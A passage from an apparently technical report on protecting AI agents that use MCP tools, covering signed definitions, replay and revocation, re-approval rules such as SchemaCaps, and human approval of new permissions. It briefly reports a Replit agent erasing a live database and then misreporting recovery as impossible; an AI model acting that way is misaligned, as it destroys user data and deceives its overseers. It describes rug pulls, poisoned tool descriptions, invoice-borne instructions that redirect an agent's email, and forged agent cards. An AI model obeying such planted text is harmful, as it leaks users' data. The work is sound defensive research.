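Any change to the definition requires a new version number and a new signature. A publisher can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. A change to the contract then also requires a new version.

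When a client receives a definition, it follows this procedure:

1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks up the version that the user approved earlier. If there isn't one, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number is unchanged, it compares the hashes. Different content under the same number counts as tampering, and the client asks the user again.
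4. If the number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version.
5. If the number is lower, it logs a warning.
6. It stores the version, hash and permissions as approved.

Step 5 is a weak point. A comment in the published pseudo-code leaves the choice to allow, warn about or block an older version to local policy, but the procedure itself continues to step 6 and records the older version as approved. If a developer copied it without adding a rule, an attacker could bring back an old, flawed version of a tool with its genuine signature.

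Step 3 also seems too lenient. Every change needs a new number, so altered content under an old number breaks the rules, and the client could refuse it without asking the user.

A larger limit is that ETDI signs a tool's definition and not the code behind it. In the paper's own example of a rug pull, a user approves a harmless tool that downloads wallpaper. Weeks later, the publisher changes the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, but leaves the version number at 1.0. If the name, schemas and API contract also stayed the same, every check would pass. Limits on the files the tool can open would stop this attack, provided that something enforces them.

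Bhatt and colleagues published sample code but no measurements of how well ETDI stops attacks or how often it would interrupt users. They also describe a version based on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software limited access to an account. In that version, a central identity provider issues tokens tied to a particular tool version and can withdraw them later. This adds some delay and another service to run.

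### Attested tool-server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) addresses the earlier decision of whether a client should use a server at all. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. An ordinary client would have offered the model every tool on those servers, perhaps including one that deletes all the user's messages.

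In his design, a server publishes a short signed document at a standard web address. The document identifies the server and its publisher and states a clearance, the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The default levels are public, internal, confidential, restricted and two higher ones, but a hospital or bank can use its own levels. The client's trust root lists which levels each key's owner may vouch for. In the strict version of the software, the trust root locks at startup so that nothing can add a key while the agent runs.

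The client admits a server only if all of these checks succeed, in this order:

1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signing key and includes a signature.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows that key to vouch for the claimed level.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The claimed level is at least as high as the task requires.
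8. If the document lists the web hosts it is valid for, the server is on one of them.

The fifth check is whether the signer has the authority to make the claim, which a genuine signature doesn't prove. Suppose the accounts agent's supplier records are confidential. The supplier server's document claims that level and its signature is valid, but the trust root lets the signer vouch only for internal data, so the client rejects the document. An accounts department would likewise reject a $50,000 payment signed by a clerk who may approve only up to $500.

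The order of the checks can't change which servers get in, because a server has to pass all eight. It does determine which reason appears in the log, and it lets the client reject many bad documents before doing any cryptography. Metere also considers the order important for security.

Even after admitting a server, the client lets the agent call only the tools on its permitted list for that server, and it refuses any other call before sending anything over the network. This list is the main control for Gmail, the case that prompted the design. Google publishes no clearance document, so the software skips the eight checks for Gmail and relies on a signed file that ships with Enclawed. That file is more like the accounts agent's manifest than a server's statement about itself.

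The server's clearance document contains no tool definitions or hashes, so it would remain valid if `send_report` gained a second recipient. Metere leaves it to separate monitoring software to detect such changes.

#### What the tests measured

The system passed all 48 automated tests, 20 of which were adversarial. In the adversarial tests, the software refused 31 disguised tool names without making any network writes. It accepted two valid clearance documents and rejected 12 invalid ones, each for the expected reason.

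In a larger campaign, a small language model, Llama 3.2, produced 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list. The names used tricks such as hidden characters, lookalike letters or an added second command. The model also forged 14,378 clearance documents. The software refused every one.

These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because the software compares each name with a short list and accepts only exact matches. A disguised name therefore fails however many are tried. The model also never had a signing key, so it couldn't have produced a valid signature. Metere notes that the result doesn't depend on how good the attacking model is. The campaign is decent evidence that the code works as designed, but it didn't test stolen keys or a server that misuses a permitted tool.

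More usefully, the adversarial tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version. It concerned whether a document was tied to the server presenting it, and Metere added the eighth check in response. He also ran the system against Google's live Gmail server, where it allowed a permitted tool and blocked an unlisted one. Since Metere's company ships the software, a test by outsiders would be worth more than a longer list of refused names.

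### Signed agent cards in A2A

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets agents find one another and hand over work. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. An agent's card tells other agents where to send requests, so a forged card can divert work to an attacker. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes a "shadowing" attack that copies a trusted card and changes only the web address.

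Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card, using the same canonicalization scheme as Sharif's draft. The signer also drops fields that hold default values before signing, and a verifier that keeps them will reject a valid card. The official Python and JavaScript software includes functions for signing cards and checking signatures.

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that publishers may sign their cards but don't have to, and that clients should check any signature they find. An attacker can easily change a card and delete its signature. A client that accepts unsigned cards has no reason to reject the altered one unless it has a record that the agent's earlier cards were signed. A company that relies on signatures should therefore require them from every agent it works with.

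The client also has to choose carefully which keys to trust. A card's signature can include a web address for fetching the public key, so an attacker can write a card that points to their own key, and the signature will match. Ghumare therefore separates checking the card's integrity from deciding whether to trust the organization behind the key.

### Stolen keys and replayed versions

If someone steals the finance systems team's key, they can sign a manifest that gives the accounts agent any permission they like. One remedy is to require a minimum number of signatures, each made with a different key, as The Update Framework, a 2010 design for protecting software updates, allows. If a manifest needs signatures from two of three managers, for example, a thief has to steal two keys.

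The framework also divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys. The root role determines which keys the other roles may use, and its own keys can stay offline. The targets role signs the hashes of the files that clients may install. The snapshot role signs a list of current version numbers, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest snapshot. Only the timestamp key needs to be in constant use, and stealing it doesn't let anyone sign a malicious file. If the company loses a key belonging to one of the other three roles, it uses the root keys to authorize a replacement.

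Sigstore, a free signing service for software, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signer uses the key once and discards it. This leaves attackers little to steal, but someone who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

Metere's limits on each key also reduce the damage from a stolen key. If a key can be used to approve access only to internal data, a thief can't use it to give a server access to confidential records. Metere's locked trust root has a drawback, since an operator would presumably have to restart the software to remove the stolen key.

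An attacker without a key can also do damage by replaying an old version, such as version 3 of the accounts agent's manifest, which still let the agent send reports to an outside auditor. The client can guard against this by storing the highest version number it has seen and refusing anything lower.

This fails on a newly installed client, which has no history. An expiry date limits the problem, but if version 3 doesn't expire until March, an attacker can keep serving it until then. The Update Framework's timestamp shortens that window. If the team signs a new timestamp every day and the client refuses any more than a day old, an attacker can keep the client on an old version for at most a day.

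Neither MCP design fully protects against replay. In Metere's, the key can expire but the clearance document can't, which he lists as future work. Sharif's March draft leaves the version number and signing date out of the signed text. If an old definition were replayed, a client that had stored the current hash would detect that the definition had changed but not why, and a new client would accept it.

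A document can also appear on the wrong server. The flaw in Metere's earlier version was of this kind. In Sharif's draft, the signature can cover the author's web address as well as the tool, which counters the problem. The address is optional in both designs, and a publisher who omits it doesn't get this protection.

### Different versions for different clients

A dishonest publisher could sign two versions of `lookup_supplier`, show the harmless one to security researchers and send the other to the accounts agent. This is called equivocation. Both signatures are valid, and each client sees a consistent history. The accounts agent's client would detect a switch after approval, because the company's manifest contains the approved hash. But the company's own signature won't help if it approved the harmful version in the first place, relying on a positive review of the harmless one.

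A transparency log makes this kind of deception visible. It is a public list that can only be added to, and clients refuse any definition that isn't on it, so the publisher has to put both versions where everyone can see them. Sigstore records signatures in such a log, and web browsers use similar ones for website certificates.

The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash represents the whole list. To prove that a definition is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. The client combines them with the hash of the definition's entry and checks that the result equals the signed root. A related proof shows that today's list begins with the whole of yesterday's, so the operator can't remove an entry without being detected.

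The operator could still show different lists to different people. Independent witnesses guard against this by signing the root hash they have seen, and clients can require several witnesses' signatures.

A log can reveal a harmful version to someone who checks it, but it cannot block that version. A public log suits widely used tools better than the accounts agent's manifest, which names internal servers and addresses that the company may want to keep private. The company could instead keep an internal log or publish only the hashes. Metere mentions a Sigstore-style log as one possible basis for a trust root, and Bernstein's developers have postponed their Sigstore check, so for agent tools this protection is still mostly at the planning stage.

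### Revocations that never arrive

Once a company learns that a key has been stolen, it has to tell every client to stop accepting it. An attacker with the key will try to block that message. Many systems keep accepting keys when they can't reach the revocation service, so blocking the message lets the attacker continue using the stolen one.

Sharif's draft requires clients that check revocations to refuse in that situation. The authority that issues identities publishes a signed list of the ones it has revoked, and clients fetch it every five minutes by default. During an outage, they may use a saved copy for up to five minutes by default. The client must get the address of the list from the authority or from its own settings. If the address came from the server under suspicion, an attacker could direct the client to a fake list that revokes nothing.

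The list's date shows when the authority last changed it. If nothing has changed for a month, the current list has a month-old date, and a client can't distinguish it from a stale copy. The draft's alternative, a signed answer about a single identity, avoids this problem by including the time of the check.

Refusing by default means that a failure of the revocation service also stops agents whose manifests are still valid. For the accounts agent, this would only delay the morning report, which does little harm. An agent that handles hospital admissions might need a backup service or a person ready to take over. Short-lived permissions reduce the dependence on revocation, because a one-day manifest expires even if no revocation message gets through. But the company then has to sign a new manifest every day, and if it automates the signing, it has to protect the key that process uses.

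### Does MCP include signed definitions?

As of late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol neither includes signed tool definitions nor requires their hashes to be published. Neither measure appears in *Key Changes*, the list of changes in the July 28 revision. That revision also removed the opening handshake between client and server, which Sharif's March draft used to agree on security settings. Designs like his need another way to agree on those settings in the new version.

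The most direct proposal is SEP-1766, which would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open on May 1, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that checks traffic between agents and servers. On November 28, the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals didn't include SEP-1766 or Metere's proposal, SEP-2809. Their absence doesn't mean that the maintainers rejected them, because a proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, and its author can revive it by finding one.

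Two recent extensions come close. The Skills extension, which became final on September 13, gives a SHA-256 hash and a size for each skill file, according to a guide from Arcade, a company that sells agent software. But the hashes cover only skills. Clients can use them to detect a damaged download, but they come from the same server as the files, so a malicious server can supply a hash that matches its malicious file. Server Cards describe a server before a client connects. They deliberately leave out the list of tools, according to *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* (dsp-ant, 2026), so signing the card wouldn't protect the tool definitions.

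Sharif revised his Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft in August, and it now expires on February 22, 2027. Another IETF draft, on finding MCP servers, has a section on signing a server's manifest. Both are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed.

MCP Hangar's developers decided to build hash checks that require an administrator to approve each new hash. They rejected automatic approval of a tool's first hash as a security risk. Sharif's draft does store the first hash automatically, which detects later changes but accepts a tool that was malicious from the start.

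### In the core protocol or outside it

Metere argues that signing belongs in the MCP specification. If every company invents its own format, a publisher has to sign the same server several times, and a client can check only the formats it knows. He says public servers don't publish signed documents today because there is no standard. A shared format would also let the official software check signatures by default. His addition would leave existing messages unchanged, and he expects it to be easier to adopt now than after many more developers build systems that trust every server they connect to.

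There is some evidence that developers skip optional security. Sharif cites a scan of 518 MCP servers in which 41% had no authentication.

One argument for keeping signing outside the core is that a bank and a hobbyist won't accept the same keys, and no protocol can choose for them. Even Metere leaves the choice of trust root to each operator. Mandatory signing would also make every small developer look after a secret key, and careless storage would lead to more thefts. Users might take "signed" to mean "safe", but a signature doesn't guarantee safety. The proposals also differ on which fields to sign, and none fully prevents replay attacks.

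A signing format could start as an MCP extension instead of going straight into the core protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension must work in two independent implementations, one for clients and one for servers, before it can become stable, and the maintainers can later move it into the core. This would test the format before everyone depended on it. But extensions are off by default, so the developers who most need the protection may never turn it on.

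The best next step seems to be an extension that sets a standard format for signed definitions and lets operators choose which keys to trust. The company that runs the accounts agent doesn't have to wait for it, because its own signed manifest works without any publisher's cooperation.

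## Deciding whether a changed tool needs new approval

The hashes in the accounts agent's manifest let the client detect any change to a tool's definition. They don't show whether the change matters, since correcting a spelling mistake and adding a recipient field both change the hash. The company therefore needs a rule for which changes need a person's approval again.

The strictest option is pinning, in which the client stores the hash of each approved definition and requires new approval after any change. This is much like ETDI's rule that every new version needs approval. A compatibility rule requires approval only if some call that used to work would now fail. A non-amplification rule requires approval only if the agent gains authority. Web browsers treat extensions in the same way, disabling one if its update adds a permission.

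The three rules give different answers for the same updates to `send_report`.

| Update to `send_report` | Pinning | Compatibility | Non-amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher rewords the description | Ask | Accept | Accept |
| The recipient field accepts any address instead of one | Ask | Accept | Ask |
| The tool gains an optional `bcc` field | Ask | Accept | Ask |
| The longest permitted subject shrinks from 120 to 80 characters | Ask | Ask | Accept |
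| The server starts copying reports to a stranger and leaves the definition alone | Accept | Accept | Accept |

No comparison of definitions can detect the change in the last row.

### Why compatibility is the wrong test

Suppose the publisher of `send_report` wrote the one-address limit into the tool's input schema, then dropped it in an update:

```
approved:  "to": { "type": "string", "enum": ["accounts-team@example.com"] }
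updated:   "to": { "type": "string" }
```

A compatibility rule accepts the update without asking anyone to approve it, because every call that worked before still works. But with the loosened schema, a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice could get the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger. The manifest's recipient rule would still block that email if the client enforces it. Where permissions name only the tool, the schema was the only limit on the tool's arguments.

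A compatible change to a tool can still alter what a model does, because the model reads the current definition before writing each call and may use a new option straight away. In the railway-ticket example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 set the new minimum and maximum prices to zero and found no trains, although its old call would still have worked. Compatibility is a sensible test for ordinary programs, because a developer fixes their calls in the code and a new option can't affect a program that never uses it.

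A real update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, shows the same problem with higher stakes. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and refused any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, with any text as its value. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *SchemaCaps* that all the old calls stayed valid, but that a rule about permitted commands no longer determined what could run. Different shells can interpret the same text differently, so a company that screened commands for dangerous Bash syntax might miss the equivalent in PowerShell.

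Some security software still ranks changes by what they break. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for software that inspects traffic between agents and servers. Its check for rug pulls treats any change to a description or schema as critical, but its separate severity table rates the removal of a parameter as critical, a new optional parameter as a warning and a reworded description as information only. Under that table, adding `bcc` to `send_report` would rank as less severe than removing it. The field-by-field comparison behind the table would also fail to detect that the `to` field had been freed, because its type is a string in both versions.

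### How SchemaCaps measures authority

SchemaCaps, which Ameur and colleagues built, checks whether a new version of a tool's schema allows anything that the old version refused. Progent makes the same check when an agent's policy changes.

The comparison uses effective values, because an argument can matter even when a call leaves it out. An argument's effective value is the value given in the call or, if the call omits it, the default declared in the schema. If the schema declares no default, the effective value is ⊥, which means the server determines the value.

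*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the effect of omitting an argument can change between versions of a tool. When a call supplies only a name, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server creates a public code repository, while version 1.4.0 creates a private one. SchemaCaps can detect a changed default only if the schema declares it, because a default that exists only in the server's code counts as ⊥ both before and after the change.

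An argument is authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how something runs. Examples include `shell` and an email's recipient, but not search filters, page numbers or free text. The operator can list the harmless arguments in a file that the client keeps, and all others count as authority-bearing. The server can't set these labels, so a malicious publisher gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name. By default there is no list and every argument counts as authority-bearing, which Ameur and colleagues call the label-free mode.

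Let S be the approved schema, S′ the new one, and K the authority-bearing arguments together with any fields that the schema accepts without declaring them. Write π_K[S] for the set of all combinations of effective values that K can take in calls that S accepts. The update is non-amplifying if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

An update passes the test if every combination that the new schema allows was already possible under the old one. The freed recipient field fails because the old set contains one address and the new set contains every string. Desktop Commander's `shell` also fails. Its old set is {⊥}, because no call could supply the field, and the new set adds every string. If a publisher instead cut a list of five recipients to two, the new set would lie inside the old one and the update would pass.

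The definition covers combinations of arguments because arguments can depend on one another. For example, a tool might require either `id` or `full_path` to identify a file, and an update might remove that requirement. Either argument could be omitted before the update, so checking them one at a time reveals no change. After the update, both can be omitted, which leaves the choice of file to the server. SchemaCaps checks arguments separately only when the schema has no rule that links them.

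### The re-binding procedure

When a server publishes a new definition, the client decides whether to re-bind the existing approval to it or to suspend the tool:

1. If the server's identity has changed, the client suspends the tool. The identity consists of the hash of the command that starts the server and the name that the server reports.
2. If the operator's file now labels as harmless an argument that the client had been tracking as authority-bearing, the client suspends the tool.
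3. If the tool's safety hints have become riskier, the client suspends it. This happens when a tool no longer claims to be read-only, for instance.
4. If the input schema is identical, the client accepts the new definition, even if the description has changed.
5. If the old schema links several arguments, or if a schema refers to a definition that the client can't resolve, the client suspends the tool because it can't decide.
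6. For each argument not labeled harmless, the client looks for particular kinds of widening. These include a new argument where the old schema refused extra fields, a changed default, a required argument that has become optional or disappeared, and a schema that starts accepting undeclared fields. Any of them suspends the tool.
7. The client then checks that each argument's new set of values lies within the old set, and suspends the tool unless the answer is a definite yes.
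8. If every check passes, the client stores the new schema's hash and adds a signed entry to its log.

Whoever granted the permission can approve a suspended tool, approve it with tighter limits or refuse it. The suspension also ends if the publisher releases a later version that stays within the approved schema.

The hints in step 3 are weak evidence. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four of them and warns that clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. A dishonest publisher can label a tool read-only from the start and never change the hint. The check is still useful because an honest publisher may update the hint when a tool becomes riskier.

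No algorithm can decide for every pair of JSON schemas whether one accepts only what the other accepts, so any checker will leave some cases undecided. Steps 5 and 7 send uncertain cases to a person because accepting a change by mistake would give the agent new authority that nobody approved, and an unnecessary question takes only a minute to answer.

Uncertain cases may become more common because the July revision of the Model Context Protocol lets input schemas use alternatives, conditions and references, the features that most often force SchemaCaps to ask for approval. The pilot described below produced only 20 undecided cases, but most of the releases it covered came out before the revision.

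### What is proved and what is only tested

Ameur and colleagues proved that silent updates can't add up to a wider range of permitted values, and the program Coq checked the proof. If each version's permitted values lie within those of the version before, the last version's lie within the first's. This deals with slow rug pulls, because each small expansion that shows in the schema needs its own approval, although a person could still approve twenty in a row.

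The proof assumes that each comparison is correct, but the comparisons come from an existing program, jsonsubschema, which makes mistakes. In 4 of 17 probes, it wrongly reported that an unrestricted true-or-false argument was no wider than a restricted one. Ameur and colleagues worked around this error and added a random search for calls that the new schema accepts and the old one rejects. On 314 pairs of schemas that should have failed, the original program passed 37 and the corrected checker passed none. The corrected checker is well tested, but nobody has proved that it is always right.

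The procedure also had errors. In a benchmark of 600 artificial changes, 330 of which widened a tool, the version that the paper's reviewers saw silently accepted 27 of the widenings. In 24 cases, the change had removed a field that was required or had a default. Removing a field looks like a narrowing, which may explain the mistake. If `send_report` lost its recipient field, the agent could no longer choose a wrong address, but the server would choose the recipient instead. In the other three cases, a newly declared field accepted values that the old schema had refused when the field was undeclared.

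The program that audited the pilot's results also overlooked removed fields, so it couldn't have exposed the error. After the fix, SchemaCaps missed none of the 330 widenings, and none of 333 in a second set where the reviewed version had missed 33. Ameur and colleagues wrote the generator that produced both sets, so SchemaCaps could still miss kinds of change they didn't think of. The corrected rule also flagged for approval 123 of the 270 changes that were harmless by its own definition.

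### The pilot on 39 servers

Ameur and colleagues next applied the rules to real updates published between January 2025 and September 2026. They took the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm, a public store for JavaScript packages, that listed their tools without real credentials. They sampled up to 20 releases of each package. In total, 604 releases of 39 servers ran successfully, which gave 565 updates to compare.

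The updates changed the input schema of an existing tool 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were compatible with all old calls, and 412 of the 580 widened at least one argument or allowed undeclared fields. A compatibility rule would have accepted all 412 silently.

Most of those widenings probably matter little, since the label-free mode also counts a higher limit on search results as a widening. To find the serious ones, the researchers first used a program that flags arguments by name, which flagged 84 changes. Two of them then labeled 176 arguments without seeing the program's results, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found 10 that the program had missed, so at least 76 compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. One of the missed arguments was named `saveScript`, which is a good reason not to rely on names.

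The 84 flagged changes came from six servers, all third-party. Two servers accounted for 62 of them. One, for automating mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The other, for tracking software errors, added a choice of regional web address to 15 tools. The sample is also not random, and it leaves out servers that clients reach over the web. It shows that popular servers do widen tools in ways that a compatibility rule misses, but not how often this happens across all MCP servers.

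The researchers also replayed six of the real widenings, including Desktop Commander's `shell`, an argument named `webhookUrl` in the web-scraping server Firecrawl, and one that selects a target project in GitLab, a site for sharing code. Compatibility accepted all six, while pinning and SchemaCaps suspended them. The replay didn't run a model or the servers, so it tested the decisions and not an actual attack.

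### How many approvals each rule requires

The pilot also shows what each rule would cost the people who answer the questions.

| Rule | Approvals for changed tools | Total with 907 new tools | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 2,911 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | 2,104 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps, label-free | 645 | 1,552 | 0 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 1,524 | 412 |

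Every rule requires approval for the 907 tools that the updates added, so the choice of rule affects the total less than it affects the first column.

SchemaCaps requires only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but the two rules require approval for different changes. In 333 cases, an update only narrowed a tool. The compatibility rule requires approval for each of these because some old calls would fail. That may be useful to a developer who wants the agent to keep working, but it does not limit the agent's authority.

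For the third-party servers, full pinning would require about eight approvals per update and SchemaCaps fewer than three. Clients could group the questions from one update on a single screen. Even so, Ameur and colleagues warn that 645 questions in 21 months could lead people to approve without reading. They didn't test how many questions users would consider unnecessary.

A simpler version of the SchemaCaps rule requires approval unless the new schema accepts only calls that the old one accepted. It needs 693 approvals, so it saves nothing. It also ignores effective values, and in the pilot it silently accepted seven changes that SchemaCaps classified as widenings.

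The checks usually add little delay. In the researchers' prototype, which sits between the client and the server, checking a call took about half a millisecond. Judging a changed tool typically took 22 milliseconds, though the slowest decision took 10.5 seconds. Calls have to wait during that time, but the delay would matter little for the accounts agent's morning report.

### Which clients ask again

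On September 30, 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what happens when an approved tool's input schema widens. They tested four of them against a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session, and read source code or documentation for the other four. The new version of the tool kept the same name and description but dropped a restriction on which files it could open and added a `webhookUrl` argument.

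| Product and version | Evidence | Response to a widened tool |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript kit, 1.31.0 | Test and source code | Sends the widened call without comparing definitions |
| MCP's Python kit, 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Test and source code | Sends the widened call |
| Vercel AI SDK, 7.0.123 | Test and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code, 1.139.1 | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
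| Claude Code, 2.1.285 | Documentation | Fetches the new list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop, 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Not determinable |
| Cursor, 3.22 | Documentation | Not determinable |
| mcp-scan, 0.4.2 | Test and source code | No warning, because it hashes only the description |

None of the six products whose behavior the researchers could determine asked for new approval of a widened tool. Vercel's optional check comes closest, but it only reports that something changed. The scanner mcp-scan is now further from asking for new approval because its developers removed description pinning in version 0.4.6.

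New versions of coding products come out often, so an operator should repeat the test on the version it uses. The test needs only a small server that adds a field to a tool halfway through a session.

### Change notices and cache lifetimes

A client can apply any of these rules only after it has seen the new definition, and MCP guarantees little about when that will happen. To receive notices about the tool list, the client must open a subscription and request them, as Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) explains. The server replies with the kinds of notice it agrees to send, which may not include this one. If the connection to a server on the same computer drops, the client must subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. Sending the notice is only recommended, as it was in the previous version of Model Context Protocol, so a malicious publisher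 can choose not to send it.

*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed giving tool lists a freshness period, partly because many clients and servers struggle to keep connections open for notices. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), this period is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before it ends. A notice makes the client's stored copy out of date immediately, but if the client then can't reach the server, it may keep using that copy.

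McCaffrey notes that a malicious server could set a very long cache lifetime, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint and fetch the list again. The risk seems larger for a client that checks hashes, because its stored copy would still match the approved hash after the server had started running something else. Servers built with the official Python kit set the lifetime to zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so the problem mostly concerns servers whose developers chose a longer one.

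Long tool lists also arrive in pages, and the tools can change between one page and the next. To check a complete list, a client should fetch all the pages again from the beginning.

A notice doesn't protect a call that is already waiting, either. An MCP call doesn't identify the definition the model saw. Kim and Kang tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model left the recipient out of its call, which was safe under the definition it had read. While the call waited for permission, the server switched to a version with a different default recipient and sent a notice. Codex kept the original arguments, and all 12 calls in this test used the new default.

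The accounts agent's client can fetch the definition of `send_report` again just before sending a report, which leaves less time for an unnoticed change to matter. The manifest can also require every call to state the recipient. In Kim and Kang's tests with GitHub's server, both versions provided a private repository when a call explicitly requested one.

Clients cannot rely on MCP's public registry in place of their own records. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August and found that none included tool definitions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different web host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients also store the approved host and require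 new consent when it changes.

Reviewing a server once is not enough. At least half of the servers that changed what they advertised did so on the day they first appeared in the registry.

### The case for plain pinning

Pinning needs only a hash function and a stored value. A programmer can check the code in an afternoon, and pinning avoids the kind of error that made the reviewed version of SchemaCaps miss 27 widenings.

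It also covers descriptions, which SchemaCaps ignores. The model reads a tool's description almost as an instruction, so a publisher could leave the schema of `lookup_supplier` alone and add a sentence telling the agent to include every supplier's bank details in its report. SchemaCaps would accept the update at step 4. Even honest edits can change what an agent does. Liu and colleagues describe a tool for fetching web pages whose new description mentioned "configurable request body support". This led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add invalid settings to a web address, so it failed to retrieve the latest research papers and published a page of old ones instead.

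It is less clear how often publishers hide malicious instructions in descriptions. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns of wording and found no obvious examples. This suggests that crude attacks of this kind are rare in the official registry, though the scan would have missed disguised text.

Software that scans descriptions for suspicious text can't replace the hash. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested such a scanner on 45 attack scenarios and 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner rejected 20 of the attacks and wrongly flagged nine harmless descriptions. Its check for encoded text found nothing, because the attackers had used a simple letter-substitution code that the check didn't cover. A stored hash would detect any later edit, however well disguised.

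Pinning also has an advantage when a publisher changes a tool's behavior and its definition together. If the definition becomes narrower or only its wording changes, SchemaCaps accepts the update, whereas pinning gives someone a reason to review the change.

The obvious drawback of pinning descriptions as well is the number of approvals it requires. Of the 1,359 approvals that SchemaCaps saved in the pilot compared with full pinning, 807 were for changes to descriptions or titles alone. An operator who used SchemaCaps for schemas but still pinned descriptions would have faced at least about 1,450 approvals, compared with 2,004 under full pinning, so the saving would have been at most about 550.

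Pinning also blocks safe calls along with unsafe ones. Kim and Kang tested six calls to GitHub's server that were pending when its version changed. After the change, three would still have created private repositories, but the other three would have created public ones. Pinning to the exact version stopped all six, and approving the new version for every call let all six through. Kim and Kang's own system, which works out each call's effect from the server's source code, completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. But the system needs access to that code, and someone must first write and review a profile of it for each server.

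Full pinning is the better choice for the accounts agent. The agent has three tools, its work rarely changes, and delaying a report while someone reads an update does little harm. A coding agent with 200 tools from a dozen publishers is a harder case. Its operator could pin descriptions for the tools that send data out or change something, and use a rule like SchemaCaps for the rest.

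## Asking a person to approve new permissions

Once the client detects a widening of permissions, somebody has to decide whether to allow it. Suppose in mid-December an accountant tells the accounts agent to also send the morning report to the company's outside auditor at `audit@example.org`. Version 3 of the manifest allowed that address, but the finance systems team removed it in version 4 after the last audit ended.

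### One request from start to finish

1. The agent proposes a call to `send_report` with the auditor's address. The client refuses the call, because the manifest lists only the team's address, and opens a request. A new tool or a widened definition would also open one.
2. The client drafts version 5 of the manifest with the extra address and computes its hash. It builds the question from the two versions and the accountant's instruction, leaving out anything the agent wrote. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer for a similar reason, since an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action.
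3. The question goes to the finance systems team, the manifest's grantor. The accountant can't answer it. Neither can the agent, provided that the approval page requires a login that the agent's computer doesn't hold.
4. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working under version 4, so the team gets its report and the auditor gets nothing. If nobody answers within two working days, the request lapses and the permissions stay as they were.
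5. If a team member approves, the software records who did so and the hash of the version they approved.
6. The signing software checks that version 4 is still current and that the draft still has the approved hash. It then signs and publishes version 5. The client runs its usual checks before loading it.
7. After the first report to the auditor, the client logs the addresses to which the mail server delivered it.

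The approval record might look like this:

```json
{
  "request_id": "accounts-request-0017",
  "current_manifest": "sha256:91c0...",
  "proposed_manifest": "sha256:e27a...",
  "change": "send_report may also write to audit@example.org",
  "requested_by": "accountant-12",
  "approved_by": "finance-systems-3",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-15T10:42:00Z",
  "use_before": "2026-12-15T18:00:00Z",
  "single_use_code": "7f3a..."
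}
```

Several of these fields come from UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approval systems. It recommends tying each approval to one exact action, one approver and an expiry time, and accepting it only once. If anything changes before the software acts, the approval is void and someone has to make a new request. The lecture also warns against relying on an agent's own account of what it did. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database and then wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible.

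Browsers differ in how they handle extension updates whose new permissions the user hasn't approved. Chrome disables an extension whose update raises its privileges until the user accepts, according to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*. Firefox keeps the previous version installed and working if the user declines, as Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* explains. Firefox's approach suits agents better because users can keep working without approving the new permissions. But if a remote server has already replaced a tool, the client has no old version to run and must suspend that tool.

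Chrome's rule compares an update with every permission the user has granted and not revoked, including ones that a later version of the extension dropped. Under that rule, the auditor's address could return without the client asking the user, because version 3 allowed it. A manifest client should instead compare the draft with version 4 alone.

### A bad question and a good one

A badly designed client might ask the finance systems team this:

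```
accounts-agent-7d20be41 requests updated permissions.
send_report: arguments.to modified (1 value -> 2 values)

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Cancel]
```

A better one would ask:

```
Let the accounts agent email reports to audit@example.org?

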